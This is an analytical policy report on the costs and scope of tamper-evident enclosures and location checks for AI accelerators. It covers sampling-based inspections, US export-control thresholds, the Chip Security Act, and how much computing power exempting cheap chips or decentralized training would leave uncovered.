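Sharing a barrier saves the same amount whatever the accelerator costs, but a failure costs a share of the accelerator's price. Large enclosures are therefore usually better for cheap chips, and small ones for expensive accelerators. The main exception is when data traffic favors a large enclosure for expensive accelerators. Hashrate Index puts the bandwidth of the links to each Rubin at 3.6 terabytes a second, twice the Blackwell figure. Many of these links would have to cross the walls of a tray-sized enclosure but could stay inside a rack-sized one.

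### Inspecting a sample

If 1 percent of a large fleet has been tampered with, it takes 299 random checks to find at least one tampered unit with 95 percent confidence, because ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1. The number rises to 2,995 if only 0.1 percent has been tampered with.

The inspector needs fewer checks for a small fleet, but they cover a much larger share of it. The inspector needs 258 checks if ten of 1,000 enclosures have been opened, and 95 if one of 100 has.

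These checks are cheap in a single data centre. At ten minutes each, 299 checks take about 50 hours. At $100 an hour, that costs $5,000, or 5 cents per accelerator in a fleet of 100,000. Even a full inspection, at the €60,000 calculated earlier from the IAEA's budget, costs €0.60 per accelerator.

Suppose the fleet has 100,000 edge modules in 10,000 factories. A random sample of 299 modules would be spread across almost as many factories. At €60,000 per visit, inspecting them would cost €18 million, or about €180 per module in the fleet, nearly half the price of an Orin Nano. If local inspectors could do each visit for €600, the cost would be €1.80 per module. That seems affordable, but inspectors would need an accurate list of where all the modules are, and a module inside a delivery robot may have moved by the time they arrive.

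Checking several modules per visit reduces travel but can miss cheating concentrated in a few factories. If 1 percent of the factories had opened all their modules, an inspector who checked all ten modules at each of 30 factories would make 300 checks but have only a 26 percent chance of visiting a cheating factory.

The calculation also treats the modules as one fleet. A sample of 299 gives good evidence about the fleet as a whole but almost none about a particular owner, because nobody has checked most of that owner's modules. An agreement that required assurance about every factory would need inspectors to visit all 10,000.

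Flagship accelerators spread across small sites are also expensive to inspect. *Verification for International AI Governance* makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across many data centres with little loss of efficiency, so verification would have to cover small data centres too. An inspection at a site with 100 accelerators costs €600 per accelerator, as calculated earlier. Four annual inspections would therefore cost €2,400 per accelerator, around 5 percent of the price of a Rubin and several times the assumed cost of its enclosure.

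### Which assumptions matter most

Most of the inputs are guesses, so the table below shows how the burden changes if they are wrong. Each column changes one input for all the hardware and keeps the others the same.

| Hardware | Original burden | Electronics cost twice as much | Barrier costs ten times as much | Cooling and assembly cost five times as much | Volume is a tenth as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
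| Rubin | 1.0% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| Jetson T5000 | 1.7% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 2.9% | 5.3% |
| RTX PRO 5500 | 2.2% | 3.1% | 6.1% | 5.0% | 3.8% |
| L4 | 3.2% | 4.8% | 8.6% | 5.6% | 6.8% |
| 16-chip board | 5.8% | 7.5% | 25% | 11% | 13% |
| Jetson Orin Nano 8GB | 8.8% | 13% | 20% | 14% | 31% |
| Cheap inference chip | 20% | 35% | 38% | 24% | 38% |

Doubling the electronics cost doesn't change the ranking. A much more expensive barrier moves the 16-chip board behind the Orin Nano, because the board has a large surface and cheap chips. More expensive cooling moves the Rubin slightly behind the T5000, and lower volumes move the T5000 behind the RTX PRO 5500. The cheap chip in its own enclosure ranks last in every case. To meet a 5 percent limit, its whole enclosure could cost at most $5. That might pay for the tamper sensors in a card reader but would leave little for a guarantee processor.

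Sharing, repairs and location can change the ranking much more. Putting cheap chips behind a shared barrier moves them from last place to the middle of the table. If missed repairs cost a Rubin owner 5 percent of the hardware's value, the burden would rise to 6 percent, slightly above that of the 16-chip board. Annual inspections at a site with only 100 Rubins would have a similar effect. The flagship's low burden therefore depends on large data centres and supervised repairs as well as its high price.

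### Cost per unit of computing power

Buyers care about an enclosure's cost as a share of the accelerator's price, but a regulator may care more about how much computing power the money protects. These measures can differ a lot because prices don't closely follow speed. TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration* compares the RTX PRO 5500 with the RTX 5090, a gaming card that launched at $1,999. Both have the same number of processing units, but the RTX PRO 5500 has more memory and a US reseller lists it at $17,999. A $250 enclosure would add 12.5 percent to the gaming card's launch price and 1.4 percent to the professional card's list price while protecting roughly the same computing power.

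The next table divides the cost of each enclosure by the accelerator's speed in trillions of 4-bit operations a second. Hashrate Index gives 50,000 for a Rubin running a trained model, and NVIDIA gives 2,070 for the T5000. The hardware writer Darth Sahara (2026) gives 4,000 for the RTX PRO 6000 in *Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell подорожала до $16 000*. This card is assumed to need the same enclosure as the RTX PRO 5500. The Orin Nano performs 67 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to *NVIDIA Unveils the Jetson Orin Nano Super*, and each is counted as two 4-bit operations. The small chips are assumed to perform 40 trillion operations a second.

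| Hardware | Enclosure cost per trillion operations a second | Accelerators needed to match one Rubin | Cost of enclosing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | 1.1 cents | 1 | $560 |
| Jetson T5000 | 4.1 cents | 24 | $2,100 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 6.3 cents | 12.5 | $3,100 |
| 16-chip board | 22 cents | 1,250 chips | $10,900 |
| Jetson Orin Nano 8GB | 26 cents | 373 | $13,100 |
| Cheap inference chip | 50 cents | 1,250 | $25,000 |

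By this measure, the gap between the Rubin and the Orin Nano is about 45 to 1, compared with 20 to 1 for the burden. The gap may be even wider, because the Orin Nano's figure assumes that the chip can skip half of a model's numbers because they are zero. Without this shortcut, its speed is 33 trillion operations a second instead of 67 trillion. The figures for the T5000 and the RTX PRO 6000 probably rely on the same shortcut, so their costs per operation could also double.

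Among mid-priced cards, enclosure costs differ less per unit of computing speed than as a share of card price. Earlier in 2026, the Latvian retailer aio.lv listed the NVIDIA RTX PRO 4500 Blackwell 32 GB GDDR7 at €2,890 before tax, or roughly $3,300. If an enclosure for this smaller, cooler card cost $130, it would add about 4 percent to the card's price, compared with 1.6 percent for the $16,000 RTX PRO 6000. Supermicro rates the server versions of the two cards at 51 and 120 trillion 32-bit operations a second, so protecting the smaller card would cost only about a fifth more per unit of speed.

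A faster chip lowers the enclosure's cost per unit of computing speed, even if its price doesn't fall. Hashrate Index puts a Blackwell accelerator at 10,000 trillion operations a second, a fifth of Rubin's speed, so a $560 enclosure would cost 5.6 cents per trillion operations a second on a Blackwell and 1.1 cents on a Rubin. NVIDIA says the Orin Nano 2 has twice the inference performance of its predecessor, which would cut the enclosure cost from 26 cents to 13 by the same measure if the new module could use the same enclosure. The buyer would still pay $35 for the enclosure, which would be a smaller share of the module's price only if the new module cost more than the old one.

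## Which hardware existing and proposed rules cover

No government yet requires AI accelerators to have tamper-evident enclosures. The closest measures are US export controls, which restrict foreign sales of fast AI chips, and the Chip Security Act, a bill that would add security requirements for many of the same chips. Both determine which chips they cover by speed and intended market rather than price. For example, the export controls cover a data-centre card that costs about half as much as an edge module they exempt.

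### How US export rules measure a chip

The US Commerce Department sorts controlled goods into numbered classes. Class 3A090 covers fast AI chips, and 4A090 covers computers and boards that contain at least one such chip. The main test is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × M × L

M is the largest number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, and L is the length in bits of the numbers it multiplies. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Manufacturers count each one as two operations, so TPP is the advertised speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits. The calculation excludes speeds that rely on skipping zeros.

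A Blackwell accelerator such as the B200 performs 10,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 40,000. Using longer or shorter numbers changes the TPP little, because a chip typically performs half as many operations when the numbers are twice as long.

In October 2023, Commerce added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. It was concerned that buyers could otherwise combine many smaller chips to get the same computing power. The thresholds from that revision are:

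| Class | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt unless their TPP is at least 4,800. Some consumer cards above that limit can qualify for a licence exception.

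The next table applies these rules to hardware from the cost calculations. The speeds exclude gains from skipping zeros.

| Product | Price | Trillion operations a second × bits | TPP | In class 3A090? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | $32,000 | 10,000 × 4 | 40,000 | Yes |
| RTX PRO 6000 | $16,000 | 2,000 × 4 | 8,000 | Yes |
| RTX 5090 | $1,999 at launch | 1,676 × 4 | 6,700 | Yes, despite being a gaming card |
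| Jetson T5000 | $4,999 | 1,035 × 4 | 4,140 | No, because it isn't for data centres |
| L4 | $2,000–3,000 | 242 × 8 | 1,940 | Yes, because of its density |
| Jetson Orin Nano 8GB | $399 | 33 × 8 | 264 | No |
| Cheap inference chip | $100 (assumed) | 40 × 4 (assumed) | 160 | No |

The L4 has less than half the TPP of the T5000 and costs about half as much, but only the L4 needs a licence. Nvidia sells it for data centres, and its chip measures only about 294 mm², which gives it a density of 6.6. The T5000 would also fall under 3A090 if Nvidia marketed it for data centres. Its exemption assumes that its advertised speed of 2,070 trillion operations a second counts operations the chip skips because they involve zeros. If the figure excludes them, the TPP is 8,280 and the module falls under 3A090 whatever market Nvidia sells it for.

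A board with 16 of the cheap chips has a combined TPP of 2,560, but the rules apply to each chip separately, so the board is exempt. To require one shared enclosure around such a board, a regulator would need a definition based on the whole board.

The 4,800 threshold dates from 2022, when it was just below the TPP of Nvidia's A100, then a leading data-centre accelerator. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 4,992. Commerce kept the number in 2023, and a gaming card that launched at $1,999 now exceeds it. A fixed threshold covers cheaper hardware as chips improve. A successor to the T5000 that was 16 percent faster would exceed the threshold even at the same price.

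Manufacturers can also design products to fit under a threshold. The RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of about 5,300. After the 2023 revision, Nvidia released a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

Export controls offer only limited evidence of how cost affects a mandate, because they mostly add paperwork instead of hardware. A licence application costs about the same whether a large order is for cheap or expensive cards. Enclosures add to the cost of every unit, so regulators might be less willing to require them for a cheaper card like the L4. Controlled chips can also still be sold in some cases. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, notes that Washington still allows Nvidia's H200, one generation older than Blackwell, into China case by case.

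### What the Chip Security Act would require

Rep. Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop chip smuggling. The original text (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025) defined a "chip security mechanism" broadly as one that uses software, firmware, hardware or physical security. A July 2025 draft on the House Rules Committee's website added examples, including on-site audits.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Chairman Brian Mast argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that exporters need confidence that advanced chips won't reach the Chinese military. This argument applies to a cheap chip only if the chip is militarily useful.

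*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the main provisions of the Act's March version. Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to require exported chips to have a mechanism that reliably shows whether someone has illegally diverted them. The duty applies "to the maximum extent practicable" and is limited to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law. Since nobody mass-produces tamper-evident enclosures for data-centre accelerators, Commerce could hardly include them in this first requirement.

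Enclosures would be more likely to be required in the second round. Commerce would have two years from enactment to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, if it chose to. Rehman notes that the May 2025 version allowed only one year for the assessment and made the stronger mechanisms compulsory. She considers the new deadlines far too long. But engineers might need about four years for enclosures, given that CNAS estimates it would take 18 months to four years of work to secure leading chips.

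The Act would let Commerce choose among several kinds of mechanism. The fullest list is in an amendment from June 2026, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which differs in places from the March text. It includes:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic statements from a US-based company, or another entity Commerce trusts, that all the chips are accounted for
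- location checks that measure how quickly a chip answers a trusted server
- other mechanisms that show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

A tamper-evident enclosure fits the general definition, which still includes physical security. But an intact enclosure doesn't show where a chip is, so it would probably satisfy the Act only in combination with an audit or a location check. Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audit visits instead of random or short-notice ones, which gives owners time to move incriminating hardware. Owners could also move opened enclosures if inspectors announced which ones they planned to check.

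The June amendment applies only to hardware designed or marketed for data centres, which excludes edge modules and gaming cards however fast they are. It also excludes ordinary processors, network switches and any chip inside the United States. The last exclusion makes sense for a law against smuggling, but those chips are much of the hardware that an international AI agreement would need to cover.

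The amendment addresses cost mainly in the choice of mechanism. Before writing the rules, Commerce would have to produce a report that analyses the cost of possible mechanisms and recommends a set that is technically feasible and cost-effective. The report would be due within 210 days of enactment, the proposed rules within 270 days and the final rules within a year. Commerce could require different mechanisms for different regions and companies, depending on the risk of diversion. It could also waive the requirements if they placed an "undue burden" on US competitiveness and other conditions held, such as a sufficient volume of competing foreign chips.

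The two-year assessment would cover methods of preventing tampering, including their cost, their effect on performance and what it would cost an attacker to defeat them at scale. Published work on enclosures for AI accelerators mostly lacks these figures, so the assessment could be valuable even if Commerce never required an enclosure.

The amendment does not direct Commerce to require anything that may hinder a chip's functionality, such as a kill switch. A tamper-responsive enclosure that destroys the accelerator would probably count as hindering it, while one that only leaves traces of tampering probably would not. The amendment also does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, which favours checks that a manufacturer can add through a firmware update.

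### The defence bill and the official cost estimate

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that lawmakers were moving to add three export-control measures aimed at China. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for including a group of chip bills in the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed for the three bills and expects the full text within days. As of 5 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was therefore close to passing but not yet law, and its final wording could differ from both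 the March version and the June amendment.

The main official cost figure is in the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), which estimates that the bill's March version would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031. That would pay for the equivalent of ten full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 each a year, to write rules, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. If US companies exported a million covered accelerators in that time, the government's cost would be $12 per accelerator.

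This figure leaves out what manufacturers would spend on the mechanisms. US law requires the Congressional Budget Office to estimate what mandates cost private companies, but the office doesn't count new conditions on an export licence as a mandate, because exporters have no presumption of getting a licence. The only mandate it counts is that companies must provide information on request if they don't need a licence. It expects this to cost less than $214 million a year, the level at which a mandate counts as large.

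Enclosures could easily cost more than that. At the $560 per enclosure assumed earlier for a Rubin accelerator, 500,000 enclosures would cost $280 million. If Commerce made them a licence condition, the estimate would still not include that cost.

### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives privately reacted to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this", as summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

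Foster says they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment. He has an interest in presenting his bill as practical, and the association has an interest in avoiding new duties. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. This is some public evidence for Foster's position, but it doesn't settle the argument because a tool for willing customers doesn't have to withstand an owner who is trying to cheat.

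Neither side was discussing enclosures, which would need new hardware, whereas tracking can use circuits that many data-centre accelerators already contain. An industry that considers tracking potentially infeasible would probably object more strongly to enclosures. Newsroom America also reports that Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027, under which an advanced GPU would need a verified licence before it could connect. That requirement would give owners more reason to alter their hardware, which would strengthen the case for tamper protection.

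### Location checks as a cheaper alternative

A delay-based location check works because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers after t milliseconds can be at most 150t km away. If a server in Singapore gets an answer in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 km, too close to be in mainland China. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 17 milliseconds.

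An owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer. The check can therefore confirm that a chip is near a server, but it cannot prove that the chip is in a forbidden country, because a slow reply might mean smuggling or a bad connection. Network delays also make the distance limit less precise.

A 2024 study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, put the cost of such a system at under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Manufacturers might also have to pay for new firmware. Most of the cost is shared, since the same servers can check any number of chips:

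| Chips checked | Cost per chip at $1 million | Share of a $30,000 accelerator | Share of a $399 module | Share of a $100 chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100 | 0.3% | 25% | 100% |
| 100,000 | $10 | 0.03% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 1 million | $1 | 0.003% | 0.25% | 1% |

At a million units, a location check would cost $1 per chip, compared with the $20 assumed for a cheap inference chip's enclosure. This comparison assumes the chip already has a protected key and a network connection. Many edge modules work offline for long periods, and a small inference chip usually reaches the network through another processor, which would have to pass messages on without much delay.

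Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have compared location checks with other ways of tracking chips. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviews one of them, Jacob Feldgoise. The team required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and judged that only delay-based checks and physical inspections currently qualify. GPS, video inspections, mail-in inspections and inventory software all failed the security requirement, among other problems.

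The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks. This is strong evidence about relative cost, at least within the range of assumptions the team tried. Feldgoise still thinks delay-based checks have serious limitations and recommends inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up on suspicious results. He also says nobody can know how much smuggling the checks would deter.

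A location check can show that a chip is still in Malaysia, for example, but not whether its owner has rewired it, what it is computing or whether a company in China is renting it over the internet. A tamper-evident enclosure can show that the hardware is unaltered and, with a guarantee processor, what the owner used it for. It would not reveal that a smuggler had moved the chip to another country, because the enclosure would still be intact.

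The location check also works only if the chip's key stays secret. Someone who extracted the key could put it in an ordinary computer near the server and move the accelerator anywhere. An enclosure that erases the key during a break-in would prevent this.

Cheap chips need that extra protection less, at least against smugglers. If extracting a key costs $5,000 per chip, the attack may be worthwhile for a $30,000 accelerator but isn't for a $100 chip. This assumes that every chip has its own key and that the attack doesn't get much cheaper with repetition. A state trying to hide a military project might pay the $5,000 anyway, although buying unregulated chips would probably be easier.

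### Size limits in older device mandates

Television rules are a better test of how costs affect scope, because they required extra parts in millions of ordinary products. From July 1993, the Television Decoder Circuitry Act of 1990 required sets with screens of 13 inches or more to include a circuit that displays captions. Separate decoder boxes cost very roughly $200 at the time, but the Act's supporters expected a built-in circuit to cost about $5 or less. A $5 circuit would have added 2.5 percent to the price of a $200 set and 1 percent to the price of a $500 set.

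The Act's findings do not explain the 13-inch limit. Captions are hard to read on a tiny screen, and small sets were the cheapest, so either usefulness or cost could justify it. In 2010, Congress extended the duty to smaller screens where compliance is "achievable", meaning possible with reasonable effort or expense. By then, many people were watching video on phones and tablets, which was at least as important a reason for the change as cheaper circuits.

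A 1996 law applies the same 13-inch limit to the V-chip, which lets parents block programmes by their rating. The V-chip could use much of the caption circuit because broadcasters sent ratings in the same part of the signal. The added cost was probably a few dollars at most and has since become negligible. The limit is still in the law, so falling costs alone evidently don't make legislators revisit a threshold.

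The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, considered cost more openly when it required digital tuners in televisions in 2002. Manufacturers warned that a tuner could add about $200 to the price of a television, while a study for broadcasters predicted about $16 by 2006. The FCC started with the largest and most expensive sets so that higher production could lower costs before the requirement reached cheaper ones. Half of the sets of 36 inches or more needed a tuner by July 2004, and all of them a year later. Medium-sized sets came next. The original plan exempted sets under 13 inches, but in 2005 the FCC included them, with a deadline of March 2007.

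A regulator could phase in enclosures the same way, starting with flagship accelerators. But tuners became cheaper partly because televisions of every size could use similar chips. Building enclosures for kilowatt accelerators would do little to reduce the cost of enclosures for edge modules, except where the two share sensors, guarantee processors or certification work.

The EU's tachograph rules are closer to a tamper-evident enclosure. A tachograph records a vehicle's speed, distance and driving times so that officials can check whether drivers rest enough. Approved workshops seal the device and its connection to the motion sensor, then inspect the installation at least every two years. A modern unit costs very roughly €1,000 to buy and fit, which is 1 percent of the price of a €100,000 truck or 2.5 percent of the price of a €40,000 van.

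For decades the duty to fit a tachograph applied mainly to goods vehicles over 3.5 tonnes, which are more dangerous in a crash and already face stricter rules. In July 2026, the EU lowered the limit to 2.5 tonnes for vans that carry goods across borders for hire. It did so for road safety and fair competition, because hauliers were increasingly using vans for international work that the rules didn't cover. The price of a tachograph had not fallen much. Vans that make only domestic deliveries remain exempt, although the device would cost the same for them.

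## How much computing power a mandate on expensive chips would miss

Exempting cheap AI chips leaves a serious gap only if those chips can do the work an agreement is meant to govern, such as training a very capable model or running one for a forbidden purpose. Similarly, the EU can exempt domestic vans from its tachograph rules without much harm if few of them do the long-distance work that tires drivers.

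### How computing power divides between chips

The best public data come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which estimates how many dedicated AI chips the largest designers have sold. For Nvidia and AMD, it divides revenue by average chip prices. For Google, it divides Google's estimated spending on its TPU chips by the price Google probably pays its suppliers. It then converts each total into "H100-equivalents" by comparing the chip's peak 8-bit speed with that of Nvidia's H100.

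Cumulative sales reached about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The next table adds up Epoch AI's chip-by-chip estimates for the first nine months of 2025.

| Designer | H100-equivalents sold, January–September 2025 | Share | Estimated price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 6.0 million | 62% | $12,000–43,000 |
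| Google | 1.9 million | 19% | $2,900–13,000 |
| Amazon | 1.0 million | 10% | $4,000 |
| AMD | 0.5 million | 5% | $6,700–27,500 |
| Huawei | 0.4 million | 4% | $15,000–20,000 |

Most of the underlying estimates could be off by about 50 percent in either direction. Those for Amazon's chips are the least certain, and those for Nvidia's are more certain. Epoch AI's model gives 2.5 million Blackwell accelerators shipped by October 2025, while Nvidia's chief executive put the number at 3 million.

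A mandate that covered only chips priced above $10,000 would miss 28 percent of this computing power, nearly all of it in Google's and Amazon's own chips. Google's TPU v6e, for example, has 93 percent of the H100's speed but costs Google about $4,300, while Nvidia's customers pay $25,000 for an H100. Much of the difference is probably Nvidia's profit. A $250 enclosure would add about 6 percent to the cost of the TPU and 1 percent to the price of the H100.

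A speed threshold would miss much less computing power. The 4,800 TPP limit in US export rules would miss only about 1 percent of the total, mostly in H20s, which Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market.

Epoch AI's totals leave out gaming cards and chips for self-driving cars, so the consumer share needs a separate estimate. TechSpot reports that manufacturers shipped 12 million graphics cards in the third quarter of 2025. If the average card has a tenth of an H100's speed, roughly that of a mid-range gaming card, those shipments equal 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's total for the same quarter is 3.9 million, so consumer cards would make up almost a quarter of the combined total. At a twentieth of an H100's speed, they would make up 13 percent. Most of these cards are in home computers, and collecting them for one project would be very hard.

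Nobody seems to have published a similar estimate for edge modules, but their share is probably small. A million Jetson Orin Nanos would add up to about 17,000 H100-equivalents, less than 0.2 percent of the nine-month total in the table, and a million of the much faster T5000s to less than 3 percent.

A mandate could miss more computing power in older accelerators than in edge modules, at least for a while. Epoch AI estimates that total computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that growth continued and every new accelerator had an enclosure, the ones already sold would provide 30 percent of total computing power after one year and 9 percent after two.

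Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of this hardware at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The five largest AI developers used 6.1 million H100-equivalents, based on the sum of the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That was probably less than half of what was running worldwide, so a mandate that applied only to leading developers would miss far more computing power than one that applied to all fast chips.

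### Training over the internet

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that spread a training run over several of their own sites from communities that pool hardware over the internet. A mandate would cover most of the accelerators at a large company's sites, so community training is the more likely way around it.

In ordinary training, accelerators have to share their results after every batch of data. Over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second, training a 671-billion-parameter model this way would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Newer methods let each participant train alone for many steps and then send a compressed summary of what changed.

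*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest such runs. In each round, every participant trained for 30 steps, then sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes to the model, rounded to 2 bits. The participant's computer saved what this left out and added it to later rounds. Sending only the rounded changes cut the data by a factor of 146, to about 2 gigabytes a round, which a 60-megabit-per-second connection can upload in less than five minutes.

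The next table compares three training runs, all done over ordinary internet connections. Tokens are the word fragments a model learns from, and computation is estimated at the usual six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Hardware | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | More than 20 participants, each expected to have at least eight B200s | 5 × 10²³ |
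| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 112 H100s in 14 groups | 6 × 10²² |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs | 3 × 10²² |

Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B. It scored somewhat lower than Llama 2 on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, with 80.6 percent compared with 84.3. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the result is impressive for training over the internet but far from the current frontier. It is also weak evidence about cheap hardware, because twenty participants with eight B200s each would have about $5 million worth of flagship accelerators, all of which a mandate on expensive chips would cover.

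Pluralis-8B is better evidence because most of its hardware would be exempt. *Agora* (2026), from Pluralis Research, describes how machines joined and left throughout the 40-day run. Each machine held only one part of the model, so the model could be larger than any one card's memory. But the total computation was small enough that a single server with eight B200s, running at 40 percent of peak 16-bit speed, could have done it in about the same time.

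Mid-priced cards have also worked on a smaller scale. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) reports training a 2-billion-parameter model on 16 separate Nvidia L40S cards, with results comparable to centralized training. Edge devices seem further behind. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), a survey, notes that most existing systems address only one concern, such as distributing the training or splitting the model into stages.

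Training over the internet loses efficiency in two ways. First, machines spend time waiting. INTELLECT-1's machines computed for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes synchronising, or 16 percent of the total time. Second, training in separate groups achieves less with the same amount of computation. Epoch AI reports that going from one group of machines to eight has the same effect as dividing the computing power by 1.5. Extending that trend to 10,000 groups suggests a factor of 6, but nobody has tested anything close to that many groups.

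At the end of 2025, the largest training runs conducted over the internet used about a thousandth as much computation as frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Pluralis-8B used roughly 1/20,000 as much as Grok 4. The computation used in internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs. If both trends held, internet runs would catch up in five and a half years.

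Epoch AI doubts that decentralized training runs will reach frontier scale, because few projects could gather enough hardware. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days at its peak, less than a frontier run needs. Bitcoin's network is a more worrying comparison, because it has roughly $30 billion of infrastructure, enough to pay for a frontier-scale AI site. Growth in the size of decentralized runs may already have slowed. Lidin and colleagues called Covenant-72B the largest such run in March 2026, but it falls within the range Epoch AI gave for runs up to 2025.

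### Running a model takes much less hardware

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it if their hardware has enough memory. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, has 117 billion parameters, most of them stored in about 4 bits each, so it needs a little over 60 gigabytes. It fits on one 96-gigabyte RTX PRO 6000, which costs about $16,000. Three 24-gigabyte L4 cards, which cost $6,000 to $9,000 in total, could also hold it but would leave little memory for long conversations.

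Better models are usually larger. A model the size of DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters, needs about 336 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per parameter. Four RTX PRO 6000s could hold it, and they would cost about $64,000, not including the server. A mandate that started at $20,000 per accelerator would exempt all four.

Whether the missed computing power matters depends on the rule. Running a finished model doesn't break a limit on training, but a single server could be enough to break a ban on using AI for cyberattacks. A service with hundreds of millions of users still needs data centres. Deloitte expects inference to make up about two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026, up from a third in 2023, but disputes that much of this work will move to cheap edge chips.

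Training a model is also becoming harder to separate from running it. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a problem and learns from the best ones. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 project used more than 800 groups of machines this way, and producing the attempts took four times as much computation as learning from them. Machines that only produce attempts don't have to synchronise constantly, so hardware exempt from the mandate could do much of this work.

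*Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that a few years of serious effort could make rules for data-centre computation verifiable. It predicts only limited verification for AI-enabled weapons even after five years of such effort, partly because states are unlikely to let rivals examine them. Cheaper enclosures wouldn't solve that problem, so exempting edge modules in weapons would give up little that inspectors could have checked.

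### Why researchers disagree about the gap

If frontier work stays concentrated, as some researchers expect, a mandate that exempts cheap chips would miss little of it. Epoch AI thinks frontier companies are unlikely to train over the internet because they can afford more efficient data centres. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare yet* took a similar view in March 2025.

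Another concern is how quickly it gets cheaper to reproduce frontier capabilities. The RAND report *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models actors who compare the value of an AI capability with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors find it worthwhile and the authorities have more of them to monitor, so controls can weaken even if the rules stay the same. In the model, a control regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and policy can influence two of them. Measures that raise costs, such as export controls, delay the spread of a capability but may not contain it permanently.

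Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms are already weakening controls on hardware, and gives DeepSeek's competitive, low-cost models as an example. It also accepts that export controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power, so it doesn't show that hardware no longer matters.

*Verification for International AI Governance* allows for this possibility. It pessimistically assumes that training across many sites will lose little efficiency, though the evidence so far doesn't support this. It also assumes that algorithms may improve rapidly, that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that future treaties may have to cover even that work.

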